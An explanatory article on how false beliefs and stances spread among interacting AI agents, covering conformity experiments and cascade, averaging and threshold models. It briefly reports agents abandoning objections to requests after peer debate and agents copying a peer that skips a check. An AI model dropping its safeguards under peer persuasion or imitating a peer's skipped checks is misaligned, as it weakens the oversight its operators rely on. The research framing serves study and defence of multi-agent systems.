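# How false beliefs and unsafe stances spread among AI agents that persuade one another

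## What it means for a belief to pass between AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools and some form of memory. Companies have begun to run agents in groups, where they debate answers, hand work to one another, or post and read messages in a shared space. In each case, one agent reads another's output. That output can change what the second agent answers or does, and what the second agent then writes may change a third.

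Belief contagion occurs when one agent's output changes another agent's stance or conduct, and the second agent can pass the change on. A stance is the position an agent reports, or assigns probability to, when asked about a claim. Philosophers disagree over whether language models have beliefs, but an experimenter can record a stance without settling that question.

### Agents and their context

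The model is one part of an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest as scaffolding, software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, connects it to tools such as a database, and keeps notes. Many agents repeatedly plan, act and read the result.

A model's context is everything it receives at a given step, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps and anything the scaffolding has fetched. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and other agents' messages among the outside sources, and memory stores, tool logs and cached summaries among the inside ones. Another agent's guess can appear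 a few lines from a checked database entry, and the labels that distinguish them are mostly text as well.

A peer can change an agent's next answer without anyone retraining the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The model uses them to compute how probable each possible continuation is given all the text so far, so different text gives different probabilities. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this change as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y is an answer and c is the text added between the first and second time the question is asked. That text can change answers even when nobody is arguing with the model. In the paper's experiments, models read publications by or about political and historical figures,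 up to 80,000 words at a time. Afterwards, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its support-or-oppose answers on political questions, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7%.

When one agent changes another's belief, the change is limited to one run of the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore distinguish the model (the weights) from the instance (the weights plus a particular text in the context). They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two agents that run the same model can hold different beliefs before they exchange any text, and one can influence the other. A new instance with an empty context starts without the changed belief, unless a memory file or a shared document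 has kept the earlier text.

### Debate, pipeline and open network

Reid and colleagues give an example that fits all three settings in which agents influence one another. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" as "105K units" on a bar chart in a sales report.

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote often decides the final answer. Suppose three agents have to read a sales figure from a chart. One misreads the chart but explains its answer well, a second switches to that answer, and the wrong figure wins by two votes to one.

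In a pipeline, each agent works from the output of the one before. In Reid and colleagues' example, a procurement agent takes the forecast as given and places rush orders for enough materials to make 105,000 units, and a production planning agent works from the same forecast. No one asks either agent whether the forecast is right.

In an open network, agents post to and read from many others, or write to a record that all of them can search. The network's shape, meaning who can read whose messages, limits where a claim can spread. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes small networks of 18 to 42 agents. Each agent reads a feed of at most ten ranked posts with their replies, then posts, comments, reposts, likes or does nothing. In such a network, the misread sales figure could reach one agent through three different reposts. If an agent saved the figure to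 a shared record, others who had never seen the post could read it there.

Deployed systems mix these. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits a job among specialists and merges their results, forming a pipeline that branches and rejoins. The specialists generally see only their own part of the task, so they can't easily notice that the premise is off by a factor of ten.

### What passes, and by which route

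The sales figure is a factual error, and someone can check it against the chart. *Belief Cascades* used opinions such as "Public universities should be tuition-free for all citizens", which have no correct answer to check against, so changing position on one is not a mistake in itself. A view of what is permitted has a more direct effect on how an agent acts. Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model would carry out and another would refuse, had the two models argue, and asked them the same question again. An agent that drops its objection in such an exchange may well comply when the request next comes up. An agent can also pick up a way of acting without any claim being made, for instance when it sees a peer skip a check and skips it too.

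An agent may change its belief or stance because a peer gave reasons. It may also conform, adopting a view because many peers hold it, whatever their reasons. Or it may build on a peer's text without considering whether the text is true.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents change their answers because of their peers' reasoning or just because they see their peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered multiple-choice questions independently. Where the copies disagreed, each reconsidered its answer under three conditions: without seeing the others' responses, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and reasoning. Of the agents that kept their answer in the first condition, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw only the answers. Another group, about half as large, switched only when they also saw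 the reasoning.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests models on a question with no correct answer. The model takes part in an imagined meeting that must choose between "apple" and "banana" by majority vote. It is told its own preference and the others' opinions, then votes. The design draws on a distinction in social psychology between informational influence, where people treat others' views as evidence, and normative influence, where they go along with the group. Because neither option is correct, a vote that follows the majority is hard to explain as an attempt to find the truth. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) separates the routes of influence differently, by varying the number of opposing agents in one test and the length and style of their arguments in others.

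An agent that seems to defer to a majority may be responding to repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked models each question twice and, in between, inserted the same wrong answer six times, changing only who appeared to have given it. Attributing the answer to a panel of experts overturned 79.4% of initially correct answers. Repeating the line "The answer is B" with no speaker overturned 66.5%, and attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the rate to 57.4%. A plain request to double-check overturned 10.3%. The study used six small open-weight models, and in the one family tested at several sizes, the larger models were more susceptible. The exact rates may not carry over to the strongest current models, but the need to distinguish deference to a majority from a response to repetition does.

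An agent can reuse another agent's claim as a premise without being given reasons for it or seeing that many agents hold it, and this reuse can increase the number of agents that do. Li and colleagues describe how an agent stores an early error as an assumption and later encounters the same error as apparent corroboration. Several agents that copied one source look like independent witnesses. An information cascade occurs when later agents follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence.

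### How experimenters measure a stance

The simplest way to measure an agent's belief is to ask it a question and record the answer. Experimenters can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, or give the agent a task and see how it acts.

*Belief Cascades* relies on probabilities. After each round every agent sees the statement with seven options, running from strongly disagree (k = 0) to strongly agree (k = 6). With p_k as the probability of option k, rescaled so that the seven add up to 1, the stance is

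b = (1/6) · Σ k · p_k

which gives 0 for full disagreement and 1 for full agreement. An agent with 60% on "somewhat agree" (k = 5) and 40% on "neutral" (k = 3) scores (3.0 + 1.2)/6 = 0.70. The number picks up movement too small to change the favoured option. That matters because agents' messages rarely state their shifts. It also hides something: an agent split evenly between the two extremes scores 0.5, the same as one that is certain of "neutral".

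To measure changes in action, Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which each available tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated answers and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude-4-Sonnet had changed 24.9% of its stated answers and 40.0% of its actions. GPT-5 therefore moved more than twice as far as Claude-4-Sonnet in its stated answers, but about as far in its actions. When one side did all the persuading, stated answers shifted early and then levelled off, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on.

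Some of the disagreement has ordinary causes. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that on opinion-survey questions, the option with the highest first-word probability was often not the one the model then wrote. Geng and colleagues add that actions also depend on task demands and safety constraints, which a bare question may not involve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models how probable it was that a patient had a given condition and, in a separate context, what to do about the same patient. If the reported probability captured everything the model had inferred about the patient's condition, also knowing the decision would not help an observer predict whether the patient was ill. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models.

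The form of the question is a bigger problem, especially for opinions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four model families the same items in many equivalent forms and measured how often each model's answer matched its most frequent one. The average was 0.849 on factual items and 0.787 on opinion items. Paraphrasing had little effect (0.888 on opinion items), but reordering the options lowered consistency to 0.328. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, used a popular political questionnaire and found that answers also change when models do not have to pick an option.

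An experiment on contagion has to measure how often agents change their answers to the same question without hearing from a peer. Without that control, much of the change seen in a debate would be mistaken for peer influence. In Hao and colleagues' data, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered alone, ranging from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. This instability comes partly from the request to reconsider, which changed more answers than a neutral request to answer again.

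An agent given a persona may state a view it doesn't hold. In *Belief Cascades* the instructions tell each agent its stance, for example that it somewhat agrees, so its answer to the probe may be role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then had models play historical figures such as Darwin. Instructions alone got a model to identify as the character every time, but its internal representation of what was true changed little. Fine-tuning on the character's answers moved the character's false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from "false" to "true", and the model defended them under challenge 14% of the time. A different kind of training, which makes models broadly misaligned, moved some falsehoods by 0.28, and those models defended false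 claims 56% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the classifiers may track something like how likely a sentence is to appear. Peer messages also work through the context, so the stance changes they cause may be similarly shallow, but that is a guess, and an agent can still act on a shallow change, for example by sending a purchase order.

### In what sense these are beliefs

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for a language model to have beliefs. It is objecting to the argument that a model that can name the capital of France knows what the capital is, and therefore has a belief, because knowledge is a kind of belief. Minds have other states that represent the world, and belief differs from them in being subject to a standard of truth. Whether anything inside a language model is subject to that standard is a further question.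 In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions that an internal state would have to meet to count as belief-like.

Interpretationists set the bar elsewhere. On their view a system has certain beliefs and desires just in case the assumption that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder turned this into an experiment. For each of 500 cases in three areas (kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science results) they collected 16 responses from a model: probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions, bets at stated odds. They then asked whether a single number per case, a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, could predict responses they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision the assumed link was

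logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The model becomes steadily more likely to act as z rises, and α and β fix where the switch comes and how sharp it is. For capable models the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for chance. Weak models did much worse. In the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together, which is some comfort to experimenters who can only ask once.

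Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their numerical results and still deny that the models believe anything. Researchers can study contagion without settling that question, as long as an agent has a stance that an experimenter can measure, that has some bearing on what the agent does next, and that another agent's output can shift. Li and colleagues use "belief" in much this way, as an engineering term for commitments that guide later action, and do not claim that agents have human-like beliefs.

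### Why agents should be open to influence

An agent that never changed its answer in response to others could not pick up their false beliefs, but it would be useless in a debate because it could not accept corrections either. Agents can be about as open to corrections as to errors. When Hu and Qu repeated the correct answer without attributing it to a speaker, agents corrected 63.1% of their initially wrong answers, nearly the rate at which they had abandoned correct answers when the wrong one was repeated.

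In the GPT-4o debates, 960 agents that had kept their answers when working alone switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. Of these, 349 moved from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. About half of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it when working alone had no peer with the correct answer. When Hao and colleagues set the four peer answers themselves, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The jump at two looks like an adoption threshold, the number of endorsing peers at which an agent becomes more likely than not to accept a claim. Such a threshold would apply equally to false and true claims.

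Hao and colleagues also tried to make agents less likely to adopt a peer's answer, without using information about which answers were correct. Their method reduced both harmful and beneficial changes of answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

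## Mathematical models of how beliefs spread

Economists, sociologists and statisticians modelled how people influence one another's opinions decades before anyone put language models into groups. Researchers who study AI agents have borrowed three kinds of opinion model. In cascade models, agents choose one after another, and each infers what earlier agents knew from their choices. In averaging models, each agent repeatedly averages its opinion with its neighbours'. In threshold models, an agent adopts a claim once enough of its neighbours have adopted it.

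A mathematical model of how beliefs spread shows what would happen if agents followed a certain rule. Language-model agents may not follow that rule, so how the model's assumptions could fail matters as much as its results.

### Information cascades

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people arriving one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. All 100 end up at A, although the tips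 taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

The diners in the queue reason sensibly, but each one who follows the person ahead withholds information that everyone behind could have used. Banerjee calls this harm to the others a herd externality.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, present a model with an exact formula for the chance of a wrong outcome. An option is good or bad with equal probability, and agents decide in a fixed order whether to adopt or reject it. Each agent receives a private signal that is right with probability p > 1/2, and the signals are independent given whether the option is good or bad. An agent sees every earlier decision but none of the signals behind them. It picks the choice more likely to be correct, or tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

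Suppose p = 0.7. Agent 1 has only its own signal and follows it. If agent 1 adopts, agent 2 knows that agent 1's signal was favourable. Agent 2 then adopts if its own signal is also favourable. If its own signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and agent 2 tosses a coin.

Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 have both adopted, and agent 3 receives an unfavourable signal. The odds that the option is good start at 1 to 1. For each thing agent 3 has observed, it multiplies those odds by how much likelier the observation would be with a good option than with a bad one:

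- Agent 1 adopted: 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33
- Agent 2 adopted, on a favourable signal or on a coin toss: (0.7 + 0.15)/(0.3 + 0.35) ≈ 1.31
- Agent 3's own signal is unfavourable: 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43

The product is about 1.31, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the option is good, so agent 3 adopts it against its own signal. Agent 1's choice and agent 3's signal cancel exactly, leaving only the factor from agent 2's choice. That factor is (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is above 1 for any p above 1/2 because agent 2 was more likely to adopt a good option than a bad one.

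Agent 3 would have adopted with either signal, so agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3's choice. Agent 4 therefore faces the same calculation and adopts too, as does every later agent. Nothing in the model can end this pattern, which is called an information cascade.

With p = 0.7, the first two agents both choose correctly with probability p(1 + p)/2 = 0.595 and both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. The process then repeats, so the long-run chance that the line settles into a wrong cascade is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is 0.21 to the fifth power, about 0.04%.

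One agent working alone would err 30% of the time, so a line of a thousand agents improves on that by about five percentage points. If 11 agents wrote down their signals independently and took a majority vote, they would err about 7.8% of the time. The thousand agents hold far more information than the 11, but nearly all of it stays private.

Banerjee's full model has a different structure, with infinitely many options of which one is right. Each person has a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. The chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however many people take part, is

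(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

When α and β are both one half, the chance that nobody picks the right option is one in three. If the same people chose without watching each other, someone in a large enough population would almost certainly pick it. Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first n people from seeing anyone else's choice. With infinitely many options, two wrong guesses never match, so if two of those n people choose the same option, everyone after the first n knows it is right.

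The order of the agents also matters. If the best-informed agent in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model goes first, everyone copies it and the group does no better than that one agent. A well-informed agent late in the line can break a wrong cascade, because its own signal outweighs the little information in the others' choices. So it may be better to put the best-informed agents last. On this account, if a developer has the strongest model answer first and weaker models check the answer afterwards, the checks add nothing.

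Outside information can easily break a cascade, because everyone in the model knows that the agreement rests on little evidence. The odds that the option is good stay at about 3 to 1 whether two agents or two million have adopted it. If someone then publishes an unfavourable report, even one that is right only 57% of the time and so much weaker than a private signal, the next agent to receive an unfavourable signal will reject the option. Choices then depend on private signals again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect over a line of 1,000 agents with signals right 75% of the time. Without public reports, the line ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one report per 1,000 agents raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%. However, a noisy report published before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off, because the first agent's choice may then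 reveal less about its private signal.

### Cascades among copies of one model

The 7.8% error rate of the majority vote depends on the 11 signals being independent. Agents that run the same language model learned from the same text, so they are likely to be wrong about some of the same things. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that on a fraction c of questions all 11 agents receive the same signal, and that on the rest their signals are independent. Each agent is still right 70% of the time. The majority now errs with probability

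0.3c + 0.078(1 − c)

which comes to 12.3% when c is 0.2 and 18.9% when c is 0.5. More agents can shrink only the second term. With c at 0.5, a vote among a million agents would still be wrong 15% of the time. A cascade suffers less from shared signals because it wasn't using most of them anyway: its error rate at c = 0.5 rises from 24.7% to 27.3%. The advantage of voting independently over choosing in sequence falls from about 17 percentage points to about 8.

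Nobody knows the right value of c for a given group of agents, and it surely varies by subject. It isn't 1, since Smolin and Wilder found that separate runs of one model can reason their way to different probabilities about the same case. Any shared error is also a problem for Banerjee's remedy. People who guess at random among infinitely many options will never agree by accident, but two copies of a model can easily produce the same wrong answer, and their agreement then gives it false support.

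Agents also exchange more than decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which each agent sees its predecessors' signals, and there a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's choice. Banerjee similarly finds that herding disappears when choices reveal all the information behind them, for example when each person announces a best numerical estimate instead of picking one of two options. Agents that set out their evidence in a debate are closer to this favourable case than agents in a pipeline that pass on only a conclusion. How much closer depends on whether the reasons an agent writes down are the ones that led to its answer. An agent that took its answer from a peer can still write a new argument for it, and a reader could mistake that argument for new evidence.

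The cascade model's least safe assumption for language models seems to be that agents know which choices to discount. In the model, everyone understands that the tenth adoption adds no evidence beyond the second. An agent that counted ten adoptions as ten independent signals would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 rather than 3 to 1, and a contrary report would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to make it reconsider. The effect of bare repetition in Hu and Qu's tests suggests that language models lean toward counting this way. If so, cascades among them would be harder to break than the 1992 papers predict.

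### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in 1974 that involves no inference. Each agent i has an opinion x_i, a number such as the stance score between 0 and 1, and in each round it replaces that number with a weighted average of what it hears:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion, and the weights each agent gives add up to 1. If influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives its own opinion some weight, all the opinions converge on the same weighted average of the starting opinions, Σ_j π_j · x_j(0), where π_j is agent j's influence. An agent's influence depends only on the weights, and is high when influential agents give it a lot of weight.

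For example, an orchestrator might work with four specialists. Each specialist gives half its weight to its own belief and half to the orchestrator's. The orchestrator gives half to its own belief and an eighth to each specialist's. If the orchestrator starts at 1 and the specialists at 0, all five are at 0.5 after one round and stay there. The orchestrator's influence on the final belief is one half and each specialist's is one eighth, although all five follow the same rule and none is stubborn. If all five gave each other equal weight, the group would settle at 0.2.

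A group can still reach the truth under this rule, even though the rule takes no account of what is true. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, suppose that each agent starts with an independent noisy estimate of some true value. They prove that the opinions of a growing group converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero, in which case the individual errors average out. An orchestrator that keeps half the influence violates this condition however many specialists it has, because half of its initial error always remains in the consensus. Golub and Jackson also show that the speed at which a group reaches consensus has no bearing on whether the consensus is right.

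In DeGroot's model, opinions in a connected group always merge. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, wanted a model that would also cover groups whose members go on disagreeing. In theirs, the conditions that produced an agent's first opinion keep acting on it in every later round. With γ as the weight on the first opinion, a common form of their rule is

x_i(t+1) = γ · x_i(0) + (1 − γ) · Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)

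When γ is 0, the model reduces to DeGroot's rule. For a language-model agent, the lasting conditions would include its training, its instructions and any documents that stay in its context.

The weight on the first opinion decides how much damage a stubborn agent can do. Suppose one agent holds the value 1 and never moves, and four others start at 0. Each of the four gives equal weight to its four peers, so a quarter of what it hears comes from the stubborn agent. By symmetry the four always share one value x, and when x stops changing it satisfies

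x = (1 − γ)(1/4 + 3x/4), so x = (1 − γ)/(1 + 3γ)

| Weight on first opinion (γ) | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1 |

If the four ordinary agents give no weight to their first opinions (γ = 0), they end up at exactly the stubborn agent's position, because they hear only one another and the stubborn agent, which never changes its opinion. Adding ordinary agents doesn't change this result. With n of them, the settled value is (1 − γ)/(1 + (n − 1)γ), which is still 1 when γ is 0. But if they give even a little weight to their first opinions, adding agents moves the settled value away from the stubborn agent's position. At γ = 0.1, four ordinary agents settle at 0.69 and twenty settle at 0.31.

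Many experimental debates stop after a few rounds, before the three groups in the table have moved as far apart as they eventually will. A short debate can therefore make agents look better protected against a stubborn peer than they would be in a system that runs for days.

The same weight also hinders corrections. If only the stubborn agent has read the chart correctly, a γ of 0.4 leaves the others' beliefs at 0.27 instead of the correct value of 1.

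Friedkin and Johnsen caution that agents whose final opinions track the average opinion of their peers may not be conforming to a group norm. The average also predicts opinions in groups that have no norm, where each peer exerts its own influence and final opinions remain scattered. Showing that agents follow a group because it is a group requires separate evidence, such as the vote between "apple" and "banana" described earlier.

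### Testing the averaging model on language models

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's model in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They ran networks of 20 agents for 80 rounds. All the agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and discussed one of eight topics, including Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent's first prompt told it to be for, against or neutral. In every round, each agent read its own last message and its neighbours', then wrote a new one.

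Yazici and colleagues wrote DeGroot's weights into the agents' prompts. They told "self-confident" agents to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to put 60%, with the rest split equally among neighbours. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, scored each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The agents' opinions converged. In 50 runs on Bitcoin, their standard deviation fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve. Across topics, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083. It was twice as large, at 0.165, in further runs where the agents kept their characters but the prompts gave no percentages. Some of the consensus therefore came from instructing the agents to average opinions.

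But DeGroot's model did not predict where opinions would converge. Yazici and colleagues computed each network's influences, applied them to the starting opinions, and compared the forecast with the result. The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

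The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. In 150 further runs that began with a large majority on one side, groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. Yazici and colleagues suspect these leanings come from the model's training. A shared leaning also matters for the independence assumption in the voting example, because 20 copies with the same leaning are not 20 separate sources of opinion.

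DeGroot's model did predict the speed, which depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value of the table of weights. The larger |λ₂| is, the more slowly differences between parts of the network even out. Disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, which is one round when λ₂ is 0.5 and between six and seven when it is 0.9. The halving times in 110 runs closely matched this formula, and better-connected networks converged faster.

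A small change to the averaging rule could account for both results. Suppose that in each round every agent moves slightly toward the same default position m, which the model tends to take on that topic whatever the prompt says. The group then always ends at m, wherever it started. A pull of 3% a round closes about 91% of the group's initial distance from m in 80 rounds. It barely affects how fast the agents come to agree with one another. With λ₂ at 0.8, the halving time drops from 3.1 rounds to 2.7. This is Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with the model's own default in place of the opinion that the prompt assigned. Yazici and colleagues did not fit such a rule, so this is only a conjecture. However, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Friedkin–Johnsen model with a separate stubbornness for each agent fits groups of language models well.

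The experiment is limited because its agents were playing assigned positions on matters of opinion. A model that drifts away from a role it received in a prompt may simply be dropping the role. On a factual question, a shared default could be the correct answer, so drifting back to it would be a correction. Yazici and colleagues mention seeing similar results with other models but give no figures.

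### Thresholds

In averaging models, an agent responds a little to every message, whereas in threshold models it does nothing until enough others have acted and then switches completely.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that must act before that person does. The main example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds, given as numbers of people, are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because nobody is willing to be the second rioter.

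If F(r) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of at most r, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and the chain continues. In the altered crowd F(1%) is still 1%, so it stops at once.

In Granovetter's example, two crowds that differ in only one member end up with 1 rioter and 100 rioters. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what a group's members are like from what the group did. The same caution would apply to a safety test in which a false claim fails to spread through a group of agents. The claim may have stalled only because no remaining agent had a threshold low enough to continue the spread, and a slightly different prompt for one agent could have changed the result.

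Granovetter also lists rumours as an application. People differ in how many others they need to hear a rumour from before they believe it enough to repeat it, so the threshold measures credulity. Copies of one language model with similar instructions would probably have similar thresholds, which makes outcomes closer to all-or-nothing than in the square. If one agent starts a claim and every other agent needs a single endorsement, the claim reaches them all, but if they each need two, no other agent adopts it.

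Language models show something like thresholds. One appeared in Hao and colleagues' debates, and Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured S-shaped adoption curves in small models. But an agent that weighs evidence can also produce an S-shaped curve without following a threshold rule. Suppose it gives a claim a 5% chance at first and treats each endorsement as an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. Its probability rises to 11% after one endorsement, then to 22%, 40%, 61% and 78%, crossing one half at the fourth. An experimenter could distinguish this agent from one with a fixed threshold by changing how reliable the peers are. The agent that weighs evidence would need fewer endorsements from reliable peers and more from unreliable ones, while the agent with a fixed threshold would need the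 same number from either.

### Simple and complex contagion

The threshold also determines which networks a claim can cross. Granovetter also made the well-known argument that acquaintances in distant circles are more useful for spreading news than close friends, because close friends mostly know the same things. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) agree that this holds for simple contagions, such as a cold or a football score, where one contact is enough. They argue that it can fail for complex contagions, in which a person needs to see two or more others adopt first.

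They give several reasons why someone might wait for a second source. A new technology may be worth having only when others use it, or a protest may look illegitimate until friends join. The reason most relevant to false beliefs among agents is credibility, since a surprising story is less likely to be made up if several people tell it.

In one example, agents form a ring, and each is linked to the two nearest agents on either side. Agents 1 and 2 have adopted a claim, and every other agent adopts it once two of its contacts have. Agent 3 is linked to both 1 and 2, so it adopts. Agent 4 is linked to 2 and 3 and adopts next. The claim spreads around the ring because neighbours share neighbours. If agent 1 is also linked to agent 50 on the far side, a simple contagion, which needs only one adopting contact, starts spreading from agent 50 at once. The new link isn't enough to make agent 50 adopt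 in a complex contagion like this one, because agent 50 still has only one adopting contact.

A complex contagion can spread through a long-range bridge only if the bridge is wide enough, meaning that it contains enough links. Centola and Macy show that on a ring, a bridge needs a(a + 1)/2 links, where a is the number of endorsing contacts an agent needs before it adopts a claim. When a = 2, the bridge needs three links. Two links convert one agent on the far side, and the third link and the newly converted agent together convert that agent's neighbour. Three links placed at random will almost never be close enough together to do this. Making long links by rewiring local ones also weakens the local route. On a ring where each agent has four links, the bridge between adjacent neighbourhoods is exactly three links wide, so removing one link stops the claim there.

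Clustered networks, in which an agent's contacts are also one another's contacts, can therefore help a complex contagion spread. A random network with the same number of links spreads the early adopters' links over many different agents, so few of them have two adopters as contacts. Rewiring does less harm as agents gain connections. With ten links per agent and a threshold of two, a local bridge has 15 links and needs only three, so it still works after losing 80% of them. Some long links then speed up even a complex contagion.

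The effect of long ties depends on how strict the threshold is. In Centola and Macy's basic model, an agent that needs two endorsing contacts never adopts with only one. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion about long ties for agents that sometimes adopt below the threshold. If agent 50 has a 5% chance per round of adopting on agent 1's word alone, it is more likely than not to adopt within 14 rounds. If one of its neighbors also adopts early, the belief can start spreading from there too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent could plausibly have a low but real chance of accepting a claim from one peer, and clustering may then matter less than the 2007 model implies.

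The spread of a belief also depends on whether agents that haven't adopted it have any influence. If they have none, the belief spreads like a disease, and an agent with more contacts has more chances to catch it. If they discourage adoption, an agent with 48 contacts may need six adopters among them to be as persuaded as an agent with eight contacts is by one. Centola and Macy show that these two cases behave very differently even though the proportion is the same, because six separate adopters have to reach the first agent and only one has to reach the second. In a feed of posts, other agents can't see that an agent disagrees if it posts nothing. A system that asks every agent to state its answer gives dissenters influence, which makes it harder for a false claim to spread.

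The model depends most heavily on the difference between sources and exposures. If a contact passes on a simple contagion with probability P each time, the chance of catching it after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E, so one persistent contact is enough. A complex contagion requires exposure to different contacts, and repeated exposure to the same one has no further effect. People can usually tell who is speaking, but an agent may be swayed just by how often a claim appears in the text it reads. If so, one peer that posts a claim three times could have the same effect as three peers, and a threshold of two would not give the protection it seems to offer.

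### Where the predictions agree and differ

In all three families of models, widespread agreement is weak evidence that the group is right. A cascade of any length depends more on the choices of two agents than on those of the rest. Agents in a connected group who average their beliefs converge whatever they believed at first, and a threshold rule works the same way for true and false claims. Very few agents can also decide the outcome in each family: the first two agents in a cascade, a stubborn agent in an averaging model, or the first rioter in a threshold model.

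The models differ in how much effect they give one more endorsement. In a cascade, the first two matching choices count and later ones add nothing. For an averaging agent, each additional endorser of equal weight adds the same amount. A threshold agent does not respond until the number of endorsements reaches its threshold. An experimenter can compare these patterns by varying the number of endorsing peers while keeping their arguments fixed, provided the test also distinguishes a threshold from the weighing of evidence.

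The effect of adding links between agents also depends on the model. More links speed up agreement among averaging agents, and can help or hinder a complex contagion depending on where they go and what the silent agents do. In a cascade, the links that matter are those to the first few agents. Cutting them improves the group's accuracy because those agents then have to use their own information.

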